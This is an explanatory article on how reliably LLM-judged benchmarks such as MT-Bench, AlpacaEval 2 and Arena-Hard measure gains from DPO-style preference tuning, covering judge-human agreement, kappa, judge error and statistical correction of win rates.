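# How reliably LLM-judged benchmarks such as MT-Bench measure gains from preference tuning

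## How a judge-scored benchmark works and what a tuning gain claims

In a judge-scored benchmark, one language model, called the judge, grades other models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. Depending on the benchmark, the judge scores each answer by itself or picks the better of two. The judge-scored benchmarks that appear most often in research papers are MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, all from 2023 or 2024.

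A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but such tests barely measure whether a chatbot follows instructions or keeps up a conversation. People can judge that, but this takes time and money. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) estimate that an LLM judge does it for $10 to $20 per model.

Much of the demand comes from research on preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, so that it produces more answers like the better one. A typical paper proposes a new tuning method, runs one or more of the three benchmarks before and after tuning, and reports that the score rose. What the rise shows depends on how the training and scoring work.

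### Preference tuning

A language model is first trained to predict text from a very large corpus. This gives it knowledge and some skills, but no settled habit of answering questions. Developers usually instil that habit with supervised fine-tuning, in which they continue training the model on example conversations and it learns to imitate the answers. Preference tuning comes next. It uses a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label that marks the better one. These labels are often easier to collect than expert-written answers, since picking the better of two texts takes less work than writing a good one.

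The older way to use the labels is to train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then to apply reinforcement learning so that the language model earns high predicted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the second model. Their method, DPO, begins with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in hidden quality into a chance of winning. If answer $y_1$ to prompt $x$ has quality $r(x,y_1)$ and answer $y_2$ has quality $r(x,y_2)$, then

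$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Rafailov and colleagues then showed that the tuned model's own probabilities can stand in for $r$. The quality of an answer becomes $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become through tuning, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and drops out when one subtracts. That leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

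$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, g(y_w) - \beta\, g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $N$ the number of answer pairs in it, $x$ a prompt, $y_w$ the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. $g(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely tuning has made an answer. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the tuned model stays to the reference model.

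At the start of training, the two models are identical, so $g$ is zero for both answers, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the winning answer by 5 and lowered that of the losing answer by 5. The input to $\sigma$ is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The pair's effect on the weight updates has also dropped by nearly half, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

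This formula has no term for truth or usefulness, so training learns about quality only from the labels. If the labeller tended to reward length or a confident tone, the tuned model will drift towards longer or more confident-sounding answers. The labeller can be an AI model, as it is for UltraFeedback, the public dataset on which many of these papers train.

One round of DPO involves sampling two answers to each prompt, labelling the better one and minimising the loss, though many papers skip the sampling and reuse a public dataset. Iterative preference optimisation repeats the full process. After each round, the tuned model generates new answers, a labeller compares them, and the next round trains on those comparisons, often with the latest model as the new reference. The pairs then contain the current model's own mistakes, rather than the mistakes from other sources found in an old dataset.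 Human labels for every round would be expensive, so the labeller is often a reward model or a judge, which means the model trains on labels from the same sort of system that will later grade it.

### MT-Bench, from question to score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents MT-Bench, a set of 80 handwritten questions. There are ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling facts out of a text), reasoning, maths, coding, science knowledge, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has two turns. For example, one question first asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then tells the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

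The model under test answers both turns in order. The judge, GPT-4 in the original design, then grades each answer separately, without seeing other models' answers. Its standard prompt instructs it to be objective and to consider "the helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" of the answer. It must write a short explanation, then give a rating from 1 to 10 in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt doesn't define what a 6 or a 7 means or how to weigh accuracy against depth, so the judge has to set its own scale. Because level of detail is one of the criteria, a longer answer can earn a higher rating even if the judge has no bias toward length. The final score is the simple average of the ratings over 160 turns.

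Maths questions needed special treatment because the answers GPT-4 was grading could mislead it. Zheng and colleagues gave it two answers, $115 and $295, to a sum about a bookshop bill of $100, $90 and $90. GPT-4 marked $295 as correct, and its explanation included 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When given the question alone, it answered $280. On ten maths questions, with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6. The best method was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate session and then paste its solution into the grading prompt as a reference answer, which left 3 failures in 20. These reference answers can still be wrong, because they depend on the judge's own maths.

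The second turn is also difficult to judge because it depends on the first. When Zheng and colleagues compared two assistants using a separate prompt for each turn, GPT-4 confused the assistants' earlier answers. In one case, the follow-up asked for a concrete plan for "your second example". One assistant planned its own second example, an exhibit based on a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the other assistant's second example had been the *Mona Lisa*. Showing the whole conversation in one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced these errors.

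One of MT-Bench's published maths questions illustrates the scoring. The first turn gives $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, which is 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. The second turn asks for an $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$, so the first answer already shows that $x = 2$ is a solution, and it is the only real one. Suppose a model answers the first turn correctly but misses the connection and offers $x = -2$ in the second. The judge sees the reference answers and the whole conversation, and might give 10 for the first turn and 2 for the second. These two scores are invented, but in MT-Bench they would be two of the 160 scores that are averaged.

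If tuning then taught the model to spot the connection, and the 2 became a 10, its MT-Bench score would rise by 8/160, or 0.05. A gain of 0.4, which a paper would highlight, amounts to 64 rating points. The same gain could come from eight answers that went from badly wrong to right, or from 64 answers that each earned one more point for slightly better polish.

### Win rates against a baseline

In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares answers instead of scoring them on the loose 1-to-10 scale. Each benchmark pairs the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model. Ties count as half a win, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) states for its own results.

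In AlpacaEval 2, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, there are 805 single-turn instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of an early open chatbot called Alpaca. The baseline is GPT-4 Turbo. So is the judge. It sees the two answers in random order and returns a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities:

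$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} f(z_m, z_b, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the model and the baseline, and $f$ is the judge's probability. Had there been only four instructions, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the win rate would be 45%. A baseline that plays against itself scores 50%. Most papers now add a length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the figure would be if both answers had the same length.

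Current work still uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, uses the same version, GPT-4-Preview-1106, for both roles in AlpacaEval 2. A model does well there by writing answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates above GPT-4 Turbo's own.

Arena-Hard uses harder prompts. Li and colleagues started with 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They grouped the queries into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo check each query for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They removed queries with fewer than six of these qualities, and topics whose queries had a low average number of them. They then took two queries from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500 prompts,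 most of them technical problems.

The judge on Arena-Hard must first write its own answer, then compare the two models' answers with it and correct their mistakes. It then gives one of five verdicts: a significant or slight win for either model, or a tie. The judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. That gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a public table of the results, lists a score from 0 to 1 for each prompt in steps of 0.125, as averaging two five-point verdicts would produce. A slight win in one order (0.75) and a tie in the other (0.5) would average 0.625.

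The leaderboard figure takes one more step, which the benchmark's makers explain in a blog post, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). They fit the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that underlies DPO, to all the comparisons at once. Every model gets a strength $s$, and its score is the implied chance of beating the baseline, an older GPT-4 version named GPT-4-0314:

$$\text{win rate} = 100\cdot\sigma(s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{baseline}})$$

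A model of equal strength scores 50%, and one that is one unit weaker scores 27%. Big losses lower the score more than small ones. LMSYS found that this weighting helps to tell models apart, but because of it, an Arena-Hard "win rate" of 27% does not mean that the model won 135 of 500 prompts.

A win rate depends on the baseline model, and researchers sometimes change it. *SLIME* (2026) replaced the default baseline in the newer version of Arena-Hard, OpenAI's o3-mini, with a small open model, Gemma3-4B-it, because o3-mini was too strong an opponent for models with about four billion parameters. Against Gemma3-4B-it, DPO raised the win rate of a three-billion-parameter Llama model from 7.5% to 11.1%. Neither figure can be compared with a win rate against GPT-4-0314.

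### What a gain can claim

Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it captures what its users say it measures. A judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly reliable but almost useless as a measure of correctness. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts vary slightly between identical runs, and using more prompts averages out that kind of noise, but it doesn't correct a consistent bias.

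Li and colleagues test benchmarks for both reliability and validity, but use different terms. "Separability", the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap, is a measure of reliability. "Alignment with human preference" is a form of validity that treats people's votes as the target. Whether votes are the right target depends on the conclusion being drawn from the score, and a gain after tuning can support conclusions of quite different strength.

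The narrowest claim is that the judge prefers the tuned model. The benchmark measures this almost directly. The only gap is sampling error, because 80 prompts in MT-Bench or 805 in AlpacaEval stand in for all other prompts, and each answer is usually a single sample from the model.

Claiming that people prefer the tuned model goes further than claiming that the judge does, and it requires evidence that the judge's verdicts match human ones. The best-known evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Most tuning papers rely on that finding and collect no human judgments of their own. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) is an exception. It reports 107 human judgments alongside its judge scores, which is a small sample but direct evidence of human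 preference.

The largest claim is that the answers are better: more often correct, or more useful to whoever asked. Human votes are not enough to establish this either. Dubois and colleagues, who treat Chatbot Arena's votes as the standard to approximate, acknowledge that internet users may go by surface features and miss things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. LLM judges can make the same mistake. In the bookshop example, a model that learned to state $295 confidently could get a high score from GPT-4 even though that total is too high.

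One of these claims can hold without the others, as a small experiment in the original MT-Bench paper shows. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model not trained as a chatbot, on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Training on only about 3,000 well-chosen conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95 and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set, about 77 times as much text, brought MT-Bench to 6.00 and MMLU to 47.1. The small set was therefore enough for nearly all of the MT-Bench gain but little of the MMLU gain. Zheng and colleagues concluded that training on the small dataset had given the model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

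That reading is fair but easy to take too far. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs. Also, a model trained only to predict text becomes more useful when it learns to answer questions, and MMLU can't detect that improvement. The experiment does show that a large MT-Bench gain can occur with hardly any gain in knowledge, so a higher MT-Bench score is poor evidence of greater knowledge.

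These benchmarks remain standard evidence in current research. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) presents a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training, and its main table reports results on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is 19.2% for DPO and 22.7% for the new method, and the MT-Bench score rises from 6.6 to 6.9. The paper's conclusion refers to "stronger alignment performance", but the table supports only the more modest claim that GPT-4-class judges liked the new model's answers more often.

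Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, used all three benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge throughout. Their method alters DPO so that training raises the probability of the better answer as forcefully as it lowers that of the worse one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback under 16 settings for each method and reported the best result on each benchmark:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
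|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 28.5% | 28.8% | 26.3% | 7.58 |
| After DPO | 46.4% | 44.5% | 42.9% | 8.01 |
| After AdaDPO | 48.3% | 46.1% | 41.5% | 8.03 |

The step from the first row to the second is large on every benchmark, and it is hard to doubt that the judge prefers the second model's answers. The gain from DPO to AdaDPO is less clear. AdaDPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 and trails on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals overlap. Chen and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from the 0.02 difference on MT-Bench, which comes to about three rating points in total over 160 turns. Their stronger evidence for AdaDPO is its higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings, although it led on raw win rate in only 9.

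Even the large step should not be taken literally. The raw win rate of 44.5% puts an eight-billion-parameter model almost level with GPT-4 Turbo, while Arena-Hard puts it much further behind. On Arena-Hard, the DPO model scores 42.9% against GPT-4-0314, and LMSYS lists a version of GPT-4 Turbo at 78.0% against the same baseline. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those scores imply that the small model should beat GPT-4 Turbo about 17% of the time. Part of the difference between 44.5% and 17% must come from Arena-Hard's harder prompts and heavier penalty for big losses. Part may also come from GPT-4 judges favouring GPT-4 answers, a possibility that LMSYS notes beside its leaderboard.

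## How often judges agree with people, and what their errors do to a gain

Papers on preference tuning often justify using an LLM judge by citing the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. That figure, from the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, is correct, but it excludes ties and averages over pairs of models that were often far apart in quality. It also doesn't show which model the judge favours when it disagrees with people, which heavily affects the measured gain from tuning.

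### The study behind "over 80% agreement"

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models: LLaMA-13B, two chatbots built on it (Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B), and the commercial models Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, whom they counted as experts. Each rater saw a question with answers from two unnamed models and chose the better answer or a tie, first for the opening turn and then for the follow-up. The raters cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 compared the same answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

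Their measure of agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen raters, one of whom may be GPT-4, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. They calculated it with and without ties:

| Who is compared | With ties, turn 1 | With ties, turn 2 | Without ties, turn 1 | Without ties, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing two answers, and a human | 66% | 66% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4 grading answers singly, and a human | 60% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
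| Two humans | 63% | 67% | 81% | 82% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% |

The "over 80%" comes from the columns without ties. Leaving ties out cut the first-turn comparison between GPT-4 and humans from 1,343 votes to 859, so the 85% describes only the cases where the human had a preference and GPT-4 picked the same answer in both orders. Over all cases, GPT-4 and a human disagreed about a third of the time, as did two humans, so the claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans as often as they agree with each other is better supported than the 80% figure. The second row matters most for MT-Bench scores, which come from grading answers one at a time. There, with ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans slightly less often than they agreed with each other, partly because it often gave both answers the same rating.

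Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%, so the three look about equally reliable. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 reached a firm verdict on fewer pairs, largely because they changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers was swapped.

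GPT-4 agrees with people more often than people agree with each other, which Zheng and colleagues explain can happen when a judge sides with the majority. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three raters. If every question split the raters 90 to 10, two raters would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a random rater 90% of the time. The real numbers are close to that. Without ties, the majority verdict matched an individual vote 90% of the time on the first turn. That is the most any judge could have scored, and GPT-4 scored 85%. With ties, the maximum was 81% and GPT-4 scored 66%, so a good deal of its disagreement with raters came from departing from the majority verdict.

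*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026) finds a related flaw in many newer studies. They measure how often a judge agrees with pooled human labels, then compare that with how often individual humans agree with each other. Pooling smooths out individual quirks, so pooled labels are easier to agree with than one person's. The paper offers two fairer comparisons. One holds out each human in turn and scores that person against a pooled label as well. The other skips pooling and treats the judge as one more rater. A study needs a comparison like these to support a claim that a judge is as good as a human rater.

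When a rater in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters judged it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. That's possible, but people can also give in to any fluent argument. Ruling that out would require showing them equally fluent arguments for the worse answer.

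### Agreement falls when the models are close

For each pair of models, Zheng and colleagues plotted how often the judge agreed with people against the difference between the models' win rates. Agreement rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. These figures leave out ties, so random guessing would give 50%.

Preference tuning mostly produces pairs of similar models. A model keeps its knowledge and much of its phrasing after DPO, and two models tuned from the same starting model by different methods can be even more alike. The 70% end of the range is therefore a better guide than the 85% average. Comparing both models with a distant baseline such as GPT-4 Turbo only partly avoids the problem. Many of those comparisons will be easy, but their verdicts tend to be the same before and after tuning. The gain comes from prompts where the verdict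 changed, and these are more likely to be close calls.

Newer judges have the same difficulty. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave thirteen judges six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Judges were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version, and even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The experiment measured consistency rather than agreement with people, but a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places must be wrong at least once. Human raters were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs in the complex tasks, so part of the problem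 may be that two answers from one model often have no clear winner.

Similarly, LLM judges in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) agreed with one another 78% of the time overall, and least often when comparing Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-14B, two sizes of the same model.

### Newer judges and the puzzle of kappa

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, brought the MT-Bench comparison up to date. They ran 21 judges, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 comparisons with expert votes. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, much as in 2023. They also reported Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

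$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If both raters give each of two verdicts half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70.

The 21 judges scored far lower, from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points, which they attribute to chance. For MT-Bench, with three balanced verdicts, they take chance agreement, $p_e$, to be about 1/3 and say that 85% agreement then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The formula instead gives (0.85 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 at 85% agreement would require chance agreement of about 71%, and therefore verdicts heavily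 skewed towards one answer.

Ties almost certainly explain the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to cover all comparisons, with A, B and tie as possible verdicts. If the three verdicts are equally likely, the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found with ties included gives a kappa of (0.66 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.49, within the range that Norman and colleagues report. If people instead call a quarter of the comparisons ties, and a judge never does but matches people on 85% of the rest, its overall agreement is 64% and its kappa is 0.42.

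RewardBench, another benchmark in the same study, makes it possible to separate the effect of ties from that of chance agreement. Each of its 2,981 pairs has one answer labeled "better", so there are no ties. Mixtral 8x22B agreed with those labels 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with MT-Bench raters 85.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. Correcting for chance therefore lowers agreement by about 17 points on RewardBench and 37 points on MT-Bench. Roughly 20 points of the MT-Bench gap seem to come from ties.

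Norman and colleagues are right that "85% agreement" sounds better than it is, but the main reason is disagreement about ties, not chance agreement. When people and judges both see a winner, they usually see the same one. They differ much more on whether there is a winner at all. This matters for tuning, where many pairs of answers will be about equally good. Suppose people see no difference on 40% of prompts and split the rest evenly, for a true win rate of 50%. If the judge agrees on every clear case but gives the tuned model an average probability of 0.6 on the ties, the measured win rate will be 54%, with the extra four points coming entirely from prompts where people see no difference.

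Better models have barely raised agreement with MT-Bench's raters. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a kappa of 0.45. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, has 0.46, and the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has 0.51. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, which may have held some of them back. But the judges had little room to improve anyway, because two humans agree with each other only 63% to 67% of the time. That amounts to a kappa of 0.45 to 0.51 if we assume the three verdicts are equally common.

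Agreement with such votes is also weak evidence that a judge measures quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement with human labels validates a judge only if the labels are themselves valid, and describes a long record of vague instructions and undefined criteria in human evaluation. MT-Bench has the same problem, since its raters read much the same loosely worded instructions as GPT-4. If the raters and the judge both prefer answers with needless detail, their agreement will rise.

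Judges can fail even when the human labels aren't noisy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored answers from GPT-2, and their scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Scores from two small open judges correlated with the human mean at only 0.28 and 0.34. Much stronger judges also disagree with people on harder material. *DSArena* (2026) found that verdicts from Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiMo V2.6 Pro on the work of data-science agents disagreed with human votes in roughly a third of comparisons.

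### Judging correctness instead of preference

A benchmark can avoid relying on human taste by using pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 such pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, using questions with answers that a program can check. They kept the questions that it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge can't go by differences in style between models. They also removed answers that had failed the automatic check only because of their formatting.

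Tan and colleagues chose this design because they doubt that ordinary raters can judge difficult answers. People under time pressure may prefer the longer or more plausible one. In the ranking of criteria they propose, an answer must first follow the instruction, then be correct, and style counts only when two answers are equal on both.

GPT-4o did badly as a judge, getting 56.6% of the pairs right with Arena-Hard's prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, and 50.9% with a plain prompt. A judge that tossed a coin each time would have scored about 25%, because Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and marked contradictory verdicts as wrong. Their description of the plain-prompt result as no better than guessing is therefore a little too harsh. A reasoning model, o3-mini, reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting.

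A model's accuracy as a judge roughly matched its accuracy at solving the problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions. The two abilities matched less closely within individual subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct program only 64% of the time, and GPT-4o judged maths answers more accurately than it solved maths problems.

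Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on JudgeBench too, and the results look nothing like those on MT-Bench:

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

As a judge, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 for agreement with people on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A validation study based on preferences would rate it about as highly as Claude Opus 4.6, although Llama is far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table also shows how much judges have improved since 2024 at this skill, which MT-Bench agreement barely measures.

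Tuning papers that still use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge don't benefit from that improvement. GPT-4 Turbo isn't among the 21 judges tested on JudgeBench, but GPT-4o came after it and does poorly there. JudgeBench is hard by design, and a typical AlpacaEval prompt has no subtle error for the judge to find, so the low scores don't carry over directly to AlpacaEval. They do mean an old judge's preference is poor evidence that tuning made a model more correct on difficult maths, reasoning or code.

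### What errors do to a win rate

Suppose the judge compares a tuned model directly with the model before tuning, and set ties aside. Let $\pi$ be the true win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer the tuned model's answer. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge picks the tuned model when it is better, and $q_0$ the chance that it picks the old model when that one is better. The tuned model can win a verdict in two ways, by deserving it or by a mistake in its favour, so the judge reports on average

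$$p = \pi q_1 + (1-\pi)(1-q_0).$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues analyse this formula for answers that are either right or wrong. Fiedler notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that it also holds for win rates. The formula also works for AlpacaEval 2, whose judge returns probabilities, if $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the average probabilities the judge gives to the better answer.

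Take a judge that errs on 15% of prompts whichever model is better, and a true win rate of 55%. The judge reports 0.55 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.15 = 53.5%. When the two error rates are equal, with $e$ for both, the formula simplifies to

$$p - 0.5 = (1-2e)(\pi - 0.5).$$

With $e$ = 0.15, every lead shrinks to 70% of its true size. With $e$ = 0.30, the error rate that corresponds to 70% agreement on close pairs, the lead shrinks to 40%, so a true win rate of 55% is measured as 52%. Errors of this kind make a gain harder to detect, but they can't create one or turn a loss into a gain. If all judge errors were like this, a statistically clear gain reported in a paper would, if anything, be too small.

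Lopsided errors, by contrast, can create an apparent gain where there is none. Suppose the judge errs on 20% of the prompts where the old model is better, but on only 10% of those where the tuned model is better. If each model is better on half the prompts, the tuned model's measured win rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%, five points above its true rate.

| True win rate | Errors when the old model is better | Errors when the tuned model is better | Reported win rate |
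|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15% | 15% | 53.5% |
| 55% | 30% | 30% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 55.0% |
| 45% | 20% | 10% | 51.5% |

In the last row, the tuned model is worse than it was before tuning, but the judge scores it as better. With these error rates, this happens whenever the true win rate is between about 43% and 50%.

An agreement study can't distinguish the first row from the third, because the judge agrees with people 85% of the time in both. With 85% agreement, the measured win rate between two equally good models could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, reaching those extremes if all the errors favour one side. Using more prompts would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias.

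Most tuning papers instead measure the old and the tuned model separately against a fixed baseline and report the difference in win rates. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the distortion shared by the two win rates cancels, and the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. But tuning changes how a model writes, and the judge's errors may change too, for instance because the answers are longer.

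Suppose a model truly beats GPT-4 Turbo on 30% of prompts, both before and after tuning. Before tuning, the judge errs on 15% of prompts, whichever model is better, so the measured win rate is 36%. After tuning, it errs on 20% of the prompts where GPT-4 Turbo is better and 5% of those where the tuned model is better. The measured win rate is then 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 42.5%, a gain of 6.5 points, while the judge's agreement with people stays at about 85%. These error rates are invented, but a gain of that size would be large enough to report in most papers.

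### Correcting a gain with human labels

Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion by solving the formula for $\pi$:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}$$

In the example with error rates of 20% and 10%, the judge's 55% becomes (0.55 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.35/0.7 = 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, where an imperfect test distorts estimates of how common a disease is. To use it on a judge, researchers have people label a sample of comparisons and count the judge's errors in each direction.

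That sample has to be fairly large, because errors in $\hat q_0$ and $\hat q_1$ carry over into the result and the division enlarges them. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the 95% confidence interval below ten points. But the corrected score there is exactly zero, and the interval is narrower because their method cuts off the part below zero. A win rate near 50% needs more labels. With error rates of 20% and 10%, their variance formula gives an interval about 14 points wide for 200 labels and 10 points wide for 400, even with unlimited judge verdicts. An interval of 4 points, narrow enough to confirm the gains that many papers report, takes about 2,500 labels. Lee and colleagues' method can lower these numbers somewhat by labelling a small pilot sample first, then collecting more labels of the type that adds most to the uncertainty.

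Raters would label 400 questions for about $400 at the rate Zheng and colleagues paid. The bigger obstacle is that MT-Bench has only 160 turns, so researchers would have to label about half of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts or add prompts from elsewhere.

Without a judge, those 400 human labels estimate a win rate near 50% to within about five points either way, the same precision as the corrected judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out when a corrected judge improves on its human labels alone. For a win rate near 50%, equal error rates and a very large number of judge verdicts, the judge's accuracy must be above 85.4%. A judge with 85% agreement falls just short. On close pairs, where agreement is nearer 70%, researchers who use this correction would do better to ignore the judge and report the human votes.

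A newer method gets more out of the same labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human result and uses the judge only to adjust it:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose people prefer the tuned model on 48% of a labelled sample, while the judge prefers it on 53% of the same sample and 55% of all prompts. Going by the judge, the sample seems to understate the tuned model's win rate by two points. The correction adds these two points, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that reflects how far to trust the judge. With $\lambda$ = 1, the estimate is 48 + 2 = 50%. A version of the method called PPI++ sets $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. For a judge with 15% errors in each direction and plenty of unlabelled prompts, this roughly halves the labels needed, to about 200 for a ten-point interval. If the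 judge is useless, $\lambda$ is set near zero, so the judge does little harm to the estimate.

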